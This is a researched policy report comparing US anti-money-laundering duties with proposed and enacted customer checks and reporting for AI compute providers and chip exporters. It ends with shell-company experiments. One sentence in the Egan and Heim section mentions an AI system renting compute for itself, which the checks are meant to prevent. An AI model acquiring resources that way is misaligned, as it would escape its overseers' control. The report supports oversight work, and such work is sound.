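# Evidence on anti-money-laundering reporting and the case for customer checks and reporting on AI compute

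## How bank reporting works and what proportionality asks of it

Money laundering makes criminal proceeds look lawful. A drug trafficker might use cash to buy a flat through a company that is not in his name, then sell it a year later so that a bank transfer appears to explain his money. Nearly every country now has an anti-money-laundering (AML) regime, a body of law that requires banks and other firms to identify their customers, watch transactions and report some of what they see to the state. Critics say these duties cost a great deal, produce millions of reports and have little measurable effect on crime, while defenders say investigators use the reports every day. The dispute now matters outside banking because regulators have started to apply similar duties to firms that rent out computing power for artificial intelligence.

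### Where the duties came from

The American regime rests on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which, despite its name, limits bank secrecy. Congress had heard that powerful people and companies were using secret foreign accounts to get round US law, and that missing records made organised crime and insider trading easier. The Act required financial institutions to keep records of accounts and transactions and to report every cash transaction above $10,000. Judge and Kashyap, a law professor and an economist, identify two lasting features of the 1970 design in their history and assessment of the regime, *Anti-Money Laundering*. Congress left the detail to the Treasury, which can therefore widen the duties without a new statute. Congress also combined record-keeping, where the data stay at the bank until someone asks for them, with reporting, where the bank sends data to the government without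 being asked. The reporting side has grown since 1970.

Drug policy drove the next expansion. In 1986 Congress made money laundering itself a federal crime and outlawed structuring, the splitting of cash into amounts too small to trigger a report. In 1990 the Treasury created the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the bureau that receives the reports and administers the Act. FinCEN is a financial intelligence unit, an intermediary between the firms that report and the police who investigate. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 182 such units in the Egmont Group, the network through which they exchange information.

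The international standard dates from the same years. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), at first to deal with drug money, and in 1990 it issued forty recommendations, which it has since revised several times. Governments that accept them commit to making laundering a crime and to requiring firms to check customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions to a financial intelligence unit. The recommendations are not a treaty, and FATF relies on peer review to get countries to comply. It sends assessors, publishes their findings and lists the countries that fall short, and foreign banks then treat customers from a listed country with more caution.

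After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act, which required the customer checks that banks had until then resisted. The Act also raised penalties, gave firms that report suspicions more protection from lawsuits, and tightened the secrecy around those reports. Both the United States and FATF added terrorist financing to the regime's aims. This changed the task considerably, because a terrorist's backer may be sending lawful money towards a future crime, whereas a launderer hides where money came from.

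The range of firms covered also widened, largely because scrutiny of banks pushed dirty money elsewhere. In 1994 Congress required money services businesses, such as cheque cashers and remittance shops, to register with FinCEN. In 2013 FinCEN said that existing duties applied to virtual currencies, though Judge and Kashyap think few firms complied for years afterwards. Firms that must now run an AML programme include casinos, stockbrokers, mutual funds, insurers, dealers in precious metals, credit card operators and lenders, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Proposes Fundamental Reform Of AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026). Certain investment advisers were due to join them in January 2026, but FinCEN has postponed the requirement until January 2028, according to Katten's *FinCEN Finalizes 2028 Compliance Date For Adviser AML Programs* (2026).

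### One customer, from the counter to the database

Suppose a woman who owns a small restaurant through a company wants a bank account for it. The bank begins with a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which it verifies who the customer is, and who owns it, before or while serving it. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the bank must obtain at least a name, an address and an identification number before it opens an account, plus a date of birth if the customer is an individual. For the restaurant, the address is its place of business and the identification number is its taxpayer number. FinCEN and the banking agencies say the bank needs only a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's identity, and add that this check alone does not fulfill the bank's other duties.

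Because the customer is a company, the bank must also identify its beneficial owner, the person who actually owns or controls it. FinCEN added this duty in a 2016 rule to address shell companies, which do no real business and serve to hide someone's identity. Similarly, a bank that deals with an agent must identify the person for whom the agent is opening the account, according to *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the examiner manual published by the FFIEC, the council of US bank regulators.

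Monitoring starts once the account is open. *Customer identification programs for banks, savings associations, credit unions* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, pairs ongoing monitoring to find and report suspicious transactions with the upkeep of customer information "on a risk basis". That phrase lets a bank look harder at a currency dealer than at a restaurant. In practice, software flags transactions first, and staff then compare them with what they would expect of the customer. For a restaurant, that would be card receipts, some cash at weekends, wages and payments to suppliers.

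After a busy holiday weekend the owner deposits $12,400 in cash. The bank must file a currency transaction report (CTR), which is required when cash transactions by or for one person total more than $10,000 in a day. It would still have to file if she sent an employee with half the money that afternoon. The amount alone triggers a CTR, so filing one is not an allegation of wrongdoing. The IRS, the US tax authority, puts the median cash amount on the CTRs that its criminal investigators use at between $12,000 and $12,543, which is close to her deposit.

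Some months later the company receives $60,000 from a machinery exporter with which it has no evident dealings, and sends nearly all of it abroad the next morning. Here the bank has to exercise judgement. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* obliges every bank to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), the confidential report that a firm must make when it suspects a link to crime. For banks the duty generally begins at $5,000, where the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect one of three things, which FinCEN's glossary sets out:

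- the transaction may involve money laundering or another illegal activity;
- someone designed it to evade the Bank Secrecy Act;
- it has no apparent lawful purpose, or is out of character for the customer, and the bank can find no reasonable explanation after examining the facts.

The restaurant's transfer fits the last of these. Under the deadlines that FFIEC reproduces, the bank has 30 days to file a SAR after first detecting the facts, or up to 60 if it has no suspect yet. If a violation is still going on, it must also telephone the police at once. A cash deposit just below $10,000 is a weaker reason to file. FinCEN and the bank regulators told banks in October 2025 guidance that an amount near the threshold does not by itself call for a SAR, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN Publishes FAQs To Reduce Certain Compliance Burdens Associated With SAR Filings*.

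The owner will not hear about any of this, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) forbids the bank and its employees to disclose a SAR or anything that would reveal that one exists. The rule prevents a warning from spoiling an investigation, but a customer with an innocent explanation may never get the chance to offer it.

Both reports go through FinCEN's electronic filing portal into a central database, which is also a target for intruders. In November 2026 an intruder gained access to what FinCEN called a limited subset of its systems, and the bureau took some of them offline. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) reported that, as of 25 November, FinCEN had not said whether the intruder had taken or altered any data.

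A federal agent who is looking into the machinery exporter types its name into BSA Search, FinCEN's query tool, and finds the SAR on the restaurant. The agent can use the SAR as a lead, subpoena the bank's underlying records and build a case on those. According to FinCEN, 464 federal, state and local agencies had access to the tool in fiscal year 2025 and ran 2.52 million searches with it. Federal partners that connect the data to their own systems ran another 61.38 million, a volume that suggests automated list matching rather than investigators typing in names.

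Agents mostly search the database with a suspect already in mind. In the same year, 88.6% of the cases IRS criminal investigators opened had at least one report attached to the main subject, but only 11.7% began with a report. Police can also send questions to banks through FinCEN. In fiscal year 2025 they made 1,065 such requests, asking thousands of institutions about 6,883 named subjects, and received 64,259 positive responses.

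### How many reports

In April 2026, FinCEN published the latest official counts, which cover fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) and the three fiscal years before it.

| Reports filed | FY2022 | FY2023 | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARs | 4.3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million | 4.8 million |
| CTRs | 20.6 million | 20.9 million | 20.5 million | 21.5 million |

The total for 2025 comes to nearly 29 million reports, including smaller categories such as reports on foreign accounts and on cash that travellers carry across the border. About 335,000 institutions and other filers are registered to send them, but the ten largest filed about 45% of all SARs, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024*.

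*Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), the accountancy firm Forvis Mazars' digest of FinCEN data, gives 4.1 million SARs for calendar year 2025, about 700,000 fewer than the fiscal-year figure. The two periods share nine months, so the difference in dates can hardly explain the gap. FinCEN presumably counts filings differently in its two series. The fiscal-year series is safer for comparisons over time.

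The digest is still useful for counting bank filings. It attributes 2.19 million SARs in 2025 to banks, savings associations and credit unions. *Fighting Money Laundering with the Bank Secrecy Act*, a blog post by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of Congress, gave just over 975,000 for banks in 2018. If both figures cover the same institutions, bank filings more than doubled in seven years.

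The growth is steeper over a longer period. Before the SAR existed, a bank reported suspicion by sending a criminal referral form or by ticking a box on a CTR. For 1995, the last full year of this system, FinCEN counted roughly 150,000 ticked CTRs and estimated between 40,000 and 60,000 referral forms, many of them about the same events. Even if all of these are counted separately, the yearly number of suspicion reports has risen more than twentyfold. Part of that rise comes from firms that Congress and FinCEN have since required to report.

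### The proportionality test

Courts in Europe, Canada and many other places use a proportionality test to judge burdens of this kind. The test applies when the state limits a right, which for bank reporting is chiefly the right to privacy, and a measure must pass all four steps. A commonly cited version is Lord Reed's in *Bank Mellat*, a 2013 UK Supreme Court judgment about an Iranian bank that the British Treasury had shut out of the London market.

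**Legitimate aim.** The measure must pursue an objective important enough to justify limiting a right. The SAR passes easily, since hardly anyone disputes that the state may pursue launderers. But the rest of the analysis depends heavily on how the aim is worded. Evidence that investigators use the records shows success if the aim is to give them records, which is roughly what Congress intended in 1970, but it shows very little if the aim is to reduce crime. Much of the dispute over AML comes from switching between these two aims.

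**Suitability.** The measure must contribute to the aim, though it need not achieve it alone. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020) surveyed 5,257 investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies, and more than 72% reported using BSA reports in their work between 2015 and 2018. They most often found the reports useful for identifying new subjects or expanding an investigation already under way. This is respectable evidence of a link between reports and investigations, but weak evidence about the amount of laundering, and it comes from people who receive the reports without paying for them.

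**Necessity.** A measure is necessary only if no less intrusive one would serve the aim about as well. GAO cites a FinCEN analysis that found banks would have filed 65% fewer CTRs and 21% fewer SARs in 2018 if both reporting thresholds had been twice as high. If investigators could do nearly as well without those reports, the thresholds are lower than they need to be. Law enforcement agencies told GAO that they would miss the reports, and the IRS figure above gives them some support. The median CTR in IRS investigations was near $12,000, so a $20,000 threshold would remove more than half of the CTRs used there. The reports that investigators use do not seem to be much larger than the rest, so a higher threshold would reduce the number of reports without favoring the useful ones.

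There are other ways to make reporting less intrusive. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that he wanted to raise thresholds and also give banks credit for having known a client for a long time, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*.

**Balance** requires the benefit to outweigh the harm to the people affected. The easiest harm to count is the cost of compliance. In a sample of eleven banks that it did not claim was representative, GAO estimated that compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest and less than 1% at each of the three largest. But a court applying this test looks first to the person whose right is at stake, here the restaurant owner, who cannot see the file the government holds on her. Judge and Kashyap describe a three-way conflict between effective AML, civil liberties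 and access to financial services, but they think the American system could improve considerably before it had to sacrifice one of these for another. If they are right, the regime's problem is more with necessity than with balance.

FATF and bank supervisors use "proportionate" more loosely, to describe checks that are stricter for riskier customers and lighter for less risky ones. A regime can be proportionate in that sense and still fail the legal test.

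American law mostly puts a different question, which is whether the agency weighed costs and benefits. Under an executive order of 1993, an agency that plans a major rule must estimate both, consider alternatives and conclude that the benefits justify the costs. A court that reviews the rule asks whether the agency considered the relevant factors and gave reasons, and will not usually substitute its own balance. Nobody has to show that the rule is the least intrusive one that would work, and a loss of privacy, which has no market price, easily ends up as a sentence of text beside a column of dollar figures. (American courts do apply something close to the proportionality test to laws that burden speech, for instance, but the Supreme Court upheld the Bank Secrecy Act in the 1970s on other reasoning.)

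A proposed rule can still fail under the American approach. FinCEN proposed that financial institutions report transactions involving foreign mixers, services that blend many people's cryptocurrency to obscure its origin. It withdrew the proposal after commenters objected. CoinGape's *U.S. Treasury Withdraws Proposed Surveillance Rules Targeting Crypto Wallets and Mixers* quotes FinCEN's explanation that the broad definition could chill legitimate activity and "place a large reporting burden on covered financial institutions".

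### Compute, and why governments want to know who uses it

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Training compute is measured in FLOPs, each a single arithmetic operation. Training a leading model takes so many of them that most developers cannot sensibly buy and maintain the machines, so they rent time on specialised chips from compute providers, mainly large cloud companies and data-centre operators. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, give the main reasons why a government would want to know who the customers are. When they wrote, a Chinese company that US export controls barred from buying an advanced chip could lawfully use the same chip over the internet. More compute has also generally meant more capable models, so a list of the largest users would show officials who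 might be building a system that could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Providers are also well placed to monitor and restrict use. They already record chip-hours for billing, and they can cut a customer off at any time, which nobody can do with a chip that has left the country. Yet in 2023 no US cloud provider had a duty to verify who its customers were, and Egan and Heim proposed filling that gap with a scheme modelled on banks' KYC checks. In November 2026 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, issued a rule on remote access to advanced chips through data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). Exporters will need records of those data centres' customer checks, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

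## The compute rules modelled on bank rules

Egan and Heim's 2023 proposal would have required cloud companies to check and report on their largest customers, roughly as banks do. American officials have since borrowed these duties piecemeal, and the main rule now in force puts much of the work on chip sellers.

### A scheme for the largest customers

Egan and Heim propose applying the rules only above a compute threshold, since most cloud customers have nothing to do with advanced AI. They measure compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs) because a provider can calculate them by multiplying the chip-hours it already bills by the chip's speed, whatever the customer is computing. They suggested first setting the threshold at about the compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, leading models at the time. Only a handful of models were that large, and their developers could afford to comply,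 since GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ operations, a figure from a US executive order of October 2023, and a developer rents 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. One H100 can do about 990 trillion operations a second, so the rented chips add about 8.5 × 10²³ operations each day. Egan and Heim propose warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. The provider would get these warnings on day 59 and day 94, and the customer would cross the threshold on day 117. If the provider had not completed its checks by then, it would have to end the customer's access.

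The count is crude and makes models look larger than they are, because chips do not run at full speed for months on end and developers also spend compute on experiments. Those experiments may bring a developer's total use to two to four times what the finished model needed. Egan and Heim still expect few borderline cases, because they think nearly all customers will be far below or far above the threshold. An order for thousands of chips also has to go through a sales team, so a provider should usually know about a large customer long before the running total shows it.

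The threshold would have to change over time. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, and better defences against misuse would be a reason to raise it.

A customer who approached the threshold would go through a fuller identity check than the restaurant owner did. The provider would collect the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number, directors and board members. For key staff and every beneficial owner, it would need a full name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number. It would check these against official registries, ask what the compute was for and, where relevant, find out who was subletting it. Egan and Heim think customers could supply all this easily, because their banks will already have asked for it. They add that checking that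 the customer is a real legal entity would help to stop an AI system from renting compute for itself, a use with no banking precedent.

The provider would then monitor use without reading the customer's code or data. It would look for a customer who buys far more compute than the stated project needs, or who claims to be running a finished model while the pattern of use looks like training. Training a model and running one tend to differ in the type of cluster, how its chips connect and the hours billed, all of which the provider knows. Egan and Heim concede that a provider will often struggle to verify a customer's stated purpose. Some cloud companies sell "confidential" computing, which makes it technically impossible for them to see the customer's data.

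Finally, the provider would report customers who match a "high-risk" profile defined by the government. A bank uses its own judgement to decide when to file a SAR, whereas the compute provider would compare the customer with a list of factors. Some are matters of record, such as being on a US sanctions list or on the Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive certain American goods. Others would require judgement, such as a board with "significant ties" to a country of concern or funding from an unclear source. A cautious compliance officer could apply these to many companies that merely do business in China.

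Egan and Heim want a new unit in the Commerce Department to run the scheme, with power to order a provider to pause or stop service. They also want an intergovernmental body, modelled on FATF, to be set up eventually.

### Lessons from the banks

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that the bank regime cost American institutions $40.7 billion in 2022. The high threshold is their main way of limiting the expense of the compute rules. They expected the burden to fall on a small number of customers and on providers as large as Microsoft, Google and Amazon.

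They also draw a warning from the regime's early years. Between 1972 and 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting duties, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed many more reports and customers tried harder to avoid being reported. Egan and Heim conclude that a compute regulator should show early on that it will impose substantial penalties for deliberate non-compliance. The episode is good evidence that penalties make firms file, but not that the filings were useful, and Egan and Heim's summary of the bank record does not cover whether reports reduce crime.

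A developer could do the computing equivalent of structuring by splitting a large project into jobs below the threshold and placing them with different providers under different company names. Egan and Heim expect each provider to spot one customer behind several accounts, as many probably do already to enforce their own terms. Spotting a customer spread across several providers is harder, because competitors who exchange customer data may break antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what providers may share, together with a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two firms find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. Investigators could also check some customers directly, since there would be so few.

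An evader gives up more by splitting compute than by splitting cash. Making two deposits of $6,000 takes only a little extra time, but a developer who scatters the work loses the advantage of having thousands of chips in one place with fast connections between them.

### What a provider can and cannot see

The scheme depends on what a provider can observe, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines in more depth. The paper proposes that providers secure the systems they host, keep records, verify certain claims by customers and cut off those who break the rules. Banks are only one precedent for this, since airlines verify passengers' identities and laws on child sexual abuse material already oblige compute providers to report it.

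Compute providers already have much of the data these rules would need. They collect data on customers and their workloads for billing, marketing, service analysis and legal compliance. At a minimum, they know what they have charged for and have basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell large-scale training from running a finished model, and to estimate how much compute a job used. But they list resistance to evasion among the unsolved problems. A developer who knows which signals the provider relies on could try to disguise them.

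A provider cannot confirm what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the customer's code and data. With more research, confidential computing might let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

A bank sees the amount and date of a payment and who the other party is, which is often what makes the payment suspicious, as with the restaurant and the machinery exporter. A compute provider sees amounts and dates, but it cannot see what would make a job alarming, such as that it is training a model to help design a pathogen. A provider could therefore report that a customer is very large, or has lied about its identity, much more reliably than it could report that the customer is doing something dangerous.

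Some AI companies also train on their own machines and therefore have no outside provider. Heim and colleagues want the duties to cover these companies too, so that a company cannot escape them by calling its use internal. But a provider and a customer inside one company have the same interests, which makes a record kept by one a much weaker check on the other.

### The two proposals of 2024

The Commerce Department took up part of this idea in January 2024, acting on orders from two presidents. In January 2021, Donald Trump had told it to combat cyberattacks by making cloud providers verify and record the identity of people applying for accounts. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 added a requirement to report on foreign customers who train large AI models.

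The proposed rule would have required each American provider, and any foreign reseller of its services, to run a "customer identification program", a term from the bank rules. Providers would have collected a foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and IP addresses, verified the customer's identity and looked for beneficial owners. They would also have certified their programmes to Commerce every year. These checks had no compute threshold, so a foreign student renting one small server would in principle have gone through them. The proposal would also have let Commerce restrict accounts for a particular foreign person or a whole country, much as the Treasury can with banks under the PATRIOT Act.

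The reporting duty would have applied only to the largest jobs. A provider would have had 15 days to report any transaction it knew of in which a foreign customer could train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Biden's order provisionally set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations on a cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. The scheme resembles the tiered system that Egan and Heim had suggested, with light checks for everyone and heavier ones near the frontier, but theirs also covered American customers. Heim and colleagues argued for extending the official scheme to domestic customers at that scale.

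In September 2024 BIS proposed a different kind of report, which would come from AI developers themselves. A company would notify BIS every quarter if it had carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations, planned one within six months, or had acquired a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. BIS would then ask about the company's cybersecurity, who held the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model) and the results of safety tests. The nearest parallel in bank law is a traveller's declaration of cash carried across the border. Heim and colleagues had already noted that self-reports may be unreliable, because AI companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. They saw providers' records as a check, because officials would know whom to ask if a provider's bills showed a run above the threshold and no report had arrived.

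Commerce had finalised neither proposal when Trump returned to office and revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the instruction to require developer reports and reports on foreign training runs. It left Trump's own 2021 order in place, so a rule on identity checks for foreign cloud customers would still have a basis. Commerce still appears not to have finalised either proposal by December 2026, and both are best treated as dormant.

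### The rule of November 2026

BIS returned to the subject through export controls. It wanted to stop Chinese companies from renting chips in nearby countries when they could not buy them. According to a blog post in the National Law Review (2026), observers regularly listed Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) had already made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition for certain chip sales to China. The November rule extends the idea to data centres elsewhere.

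The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which binds at once while the agency takes comments. The comment period runs until 19 January 2027. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue it. The Treasury also runs the bank regime, which may help explain why so much of the rule consists of customer checks.

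Under the rule, a seller needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the data centre gives or will give restricted companies access to chips with a total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12,000,000, or about 758 H100s. TPP is a measure of computing power that BIS calculates from a chip's peak speed and the precision of its arithmetic, and adds up across chips. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia and Iran.

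TPP measures capacity, whereas the FLOPs in Egan and Heim's scheme measure work done. In 16-bit arithmetic the trigger is about 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, less than 1% of the cluster size in the developer proposal. A customer with exactly that capacity would need more than four years to finish a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the rule applies far below the scale of frontier AI. WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low and compares it with the AI Diffusion Rule, the worldwide licensing scheme the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS has now formally rescinded. That scheme let companies export more than twice as much without a licence.

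BIS adds up access across "linked data centers", which operate as one by sharing resources and workloads, much as a bank adds up one person's cash transactions over a day. Digital links count, as Morrison Foerster explains, so an operator cannot stay under the trigger by spreading Chinese customers' work over connected sites.

**The customer's customers.** Suppose a Texan server maker has an order from a data-centre operator in Norway. BIS expects the server maker to obtain information about the operator's own KYC checks and to be able to hand it over. One of the operator's customers is registered in Singapore, but its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, so it counts as Chinese. The operator's checks must cover direct and indirect ownership or control, which BIS says is meant to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. Another customer is a Norwegian firm that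 trains models on commission. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also reaches customers that train or provide models for restricted companies, so if this firm has a client in Beijing, its compute may count too.

A bank normally has to check only its customer and the customer's owners. The closest equivalent in banking to the Texan firm is an American bank that holds an account for a foreign bank and has to consider the foreign bank's anti-money-laundering record.

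The Norwegian data centre operator may refuse to discuss its customers, perhaps because its contracts forbid it. BIS treats a refusal or inability to answer as a red flag. Unless the seller resolves the red flag, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, and the seller cannot ship without a licence. Even without this presumption, "knowledge" in export law includes awareness that a prohibited use is highly probable.

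When a customer cannot answer a question, a bank may have reason to file a SAR but will often process the payment anyway, whereas a chip seller has reason not to ship. The seller sends nothing to the government at that point and keeps the information until BIS asks for it. Judge and Kashyap distinguish record-keeping from reporting in the 1970 Act, and by that distinction the seller is only keeping records.

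The duties continue after delivery. Suppliers must warn recipients that a later switch to a restricted use will need a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If the Norwegian operator takes on the Shenzhen group two years from now and passes the trigger, the operator must apply for the licence itself. Data centres that already served such customers above the trigger have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule excludes data centres that serve restricted companies only with commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content. A company that relies on this exclusion must file with BIS.

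**Monthly reports.** The rule's regular reports cover hardware. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, now need a licence whatever their use. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception for certain preapproved entities. In the first five countries, a recipient with a US headquarters or ultimate parent needs no licence if BIS receives monthly reports. Each report is due by the first business day of the following month, according to The National Law Review. It lists the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, any further end users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

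Law firms disagree about who must file the reports. Katten says the American-owned recipient must, while Morrison Foerster and WilmerHale say the supplier must. The supplier seems likelier, since the reports describe a shipment. The reports are routine, like CTRs, and show officials where chips have gone but not who rents time on them.

**Legal footing.** BIS used to advise that a firm providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because it ships nothing to the user. It also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend its powers to cloud access, which has not become law. WilmerHale finds it unclear whether BIS has the statutory authority for everything in the rule. BIS now says that an existing control applied all along where a restricted company used more than half of a data centre's compute, and it urges companies that violated this control to come forward.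 The National Law Review blog calls this reading retroactive, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable. The bank duties have a firmer legal basis, since the 1970 Act left their detail to the Treasury.

**Data centres in the United States.** The data-centre control does not apply inside the United States because, as the National Law Review blog points out, chips that stay in the country involve no export to license. The rule has no exception for American operators abroad, so a US cloud company must look out for Chinese-owned customers at its site in Frankfurt, but the same customers could rent the same chips in Virginia without triggering the rule. The proposal of January 2024 would have covered the customers in Virginia. Without it, the gap that Egan and Heim described in 2023 seems to remain open inside the United States.

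### Bank duties and their compute counterparts

In this table, "proposed" means a US agency has published a proposal but not finalised it, and "absent" means there is no US rule or official proposal, even if researchers have recommended one.

| Bank duty | Compute counterpart | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the customer's identity | Checks by US cloud providers on foreign customers | Proposed in January 2024, now dormant |
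| Identify the beneficial owner | Checks for restricted-country ownership among a foreign data centre's customers | In force, outside the United States only |
| Consider a foreign bank's anti-money-laundering record | Chip sellers' enquiries into a foreign data centre's KYC checks | In force |
| Monitor the account | Monitoring of usage from billing data, as Egan and Heim recommend | Absent as a general duty, though operators abroad must notice when restricted customers pass the TPP trigger |
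| File a CTR above a fixed amount | Reports by cloud providers on foreign customers' large training runs | Proposed in January 2024, now dormant |
| File a CTR above a fixed amount | Monthly reports on chips sent to American-owned recipients in five countries | In force, for hardware only |
| Add up one person's cash over a day | Adding up of access across linked data centres | In force |
| File a SAR on suspicion | Reports on customers who match a high-risk profile, as Egan and Heim recommend | Absent |
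| Keep SARs secret from the customer | None | Absent |
| Declare one's own cash at the border (a traveller's duty) | Quarterly reports by developers on their own training runs and clusters | Proposed in September 2024, now dormant |

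## Verifying who the customer is

A bank can use an identity check to establish that the person named on an account application exists and, if staff do the check properly, that the applicant is that person. The check doesn't reveal what the applicant plans to do with the account. The restaurant owner's passport would look the same if she were laundering a drug dealer's cash through her business. Most of the value comes later, when an investigator who has traced a crime to the account can ask the bank whose it is. A check also catches anyone who applies under a name on a sanctions list, and it presumably deters some people who would rather not give their name.

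Criminals can pass the check with a real person's stolen or bought documents, and the file then leads investigators to the wrong person. They can also apply as a shell company, which can hold accounts and own property in its own name. An agent will set one up within days for a few hundred to a few thousand dollars. The person named on its papers is often a nominee, a stand-in who may serve hundreds of companies without knowing who owns them.

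*Global Shell Games* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2014) describes how a New Zealand court convicted a woman named Lu Zhang of 74 counts of giving a false address, then released her because she plainly knew of no other crime. GT Group, the business involved, also formed shell companies that laundered money for a Mexican drug cartel. Apart from the false addresses, nothing it did broke New Zealand law. A blog post by Sharman, also called *Global Shell Games*, cites a 2011 report on 213 cases of grand corruption, 150 of which involved shell companies or, more rarely, trusts.

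FATF's approach in practice is to make the agent who sells a company, or the bank that opens its account, identify the beneficial owner. Researchers have run randomised experiments on whether they do so, as they have for few other parts of the AML regime.

### Shopping for a shell company

The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman invented 21 consultants and emailed company-formation firms in their names. Findley and colleagues report in their 2012 paper that they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries. Nearly half of the firms were American, and the researchers analysed 1,722 of these separately. Each consultant said he wanted a company to limit liability, pay less tax and keep his affairs confidential. He asked what it would cost and which identity documents the firm needed.

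The researchers varied the customer described in the email and assigned the versions to firms at random, so any difference in the answers beyond chance had to come from the email. The low-risk customer came from a country such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. Another customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. FATF's guidance lists the risk factors in the last three profiles as reasons for more scrutiny.

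A firm complied fully if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo document, usually a passport. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no documents at all. The answers in the international sample, as percentages of emails sent, were as follows.

| Customer | Emails | No reply | Refused | No documents needed | Some documents needed | Certified documents needed |
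|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 1,118 | 44.9 | 11.1 | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 53.6 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 58.1 | 10.1 | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 |
| Offers to pay extra | 381 | 49.9 | 12.3 | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 |

Findley and colleagues stress that firms were significantly less likely to demand certified documents from the customer who posed a corruption risk, but most of that drop comes from firms that never answered. Among those that did, 34% wanted certified documents from the low-risk customer, 33% from the corruption risk and 37% from the terrorism risk. This comparison is rough, because firms that still answer an alarming email may differ from the rest. Each firm seems to have asked for the same paperwork from any customer it chose to deal with, and to have shown any caution in deciding whether to reply.

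The researchers sent a harmless question to the firms that had never replied, and over 90% ignored that too, so most of the silence had nothing to do with risk. But the terrorism emails went unanswered 13 percentage points more often than the low-risk ones, and because the researchers had assigned the emails at random, that gap must be a reaction to the customer. More than a fifth of the non-replies to the terrorism emails were therefore a kind of refusal. The system screens out more terrorist financiers than one would estimate from the replies alone, though it does so by ignoring people from certain countries.

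Quoting FATF's rules to the firms or mentioning its penalties made no difference. But when the email mentioned IRS enforcement, the share of American firms offering a company without documents fell from 11.1% to 7.6%. The evidence that offering more money gets customers easier treatment is weaker than the paper's summary makes it sound. Customers who offered to pay extra received fewer demands for certified documents, but also slightly fewer offers of a company with no documents.

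The differences between countries were larger than those between customers. A customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens before one offered an untraceable company, compared with 12 in developing countries and about 8 in rich ones. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, and only 10 of the 1,722 asked for certified ones. Good Authority's *For research, we pretended to be crooks and terrorists* describes a journalist who bought one company in Belize and another in Delaware in 2012. The Belize firm followed the identity rule, while the Delaware firm asked nothing.

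The researchers collected offers but bought nothing, so a firm that said it needed no passport might still have asked for one when it received an order. They did prompt firms that hadn't said whether they required documents, which makes the answers more reliable than first replies alone.

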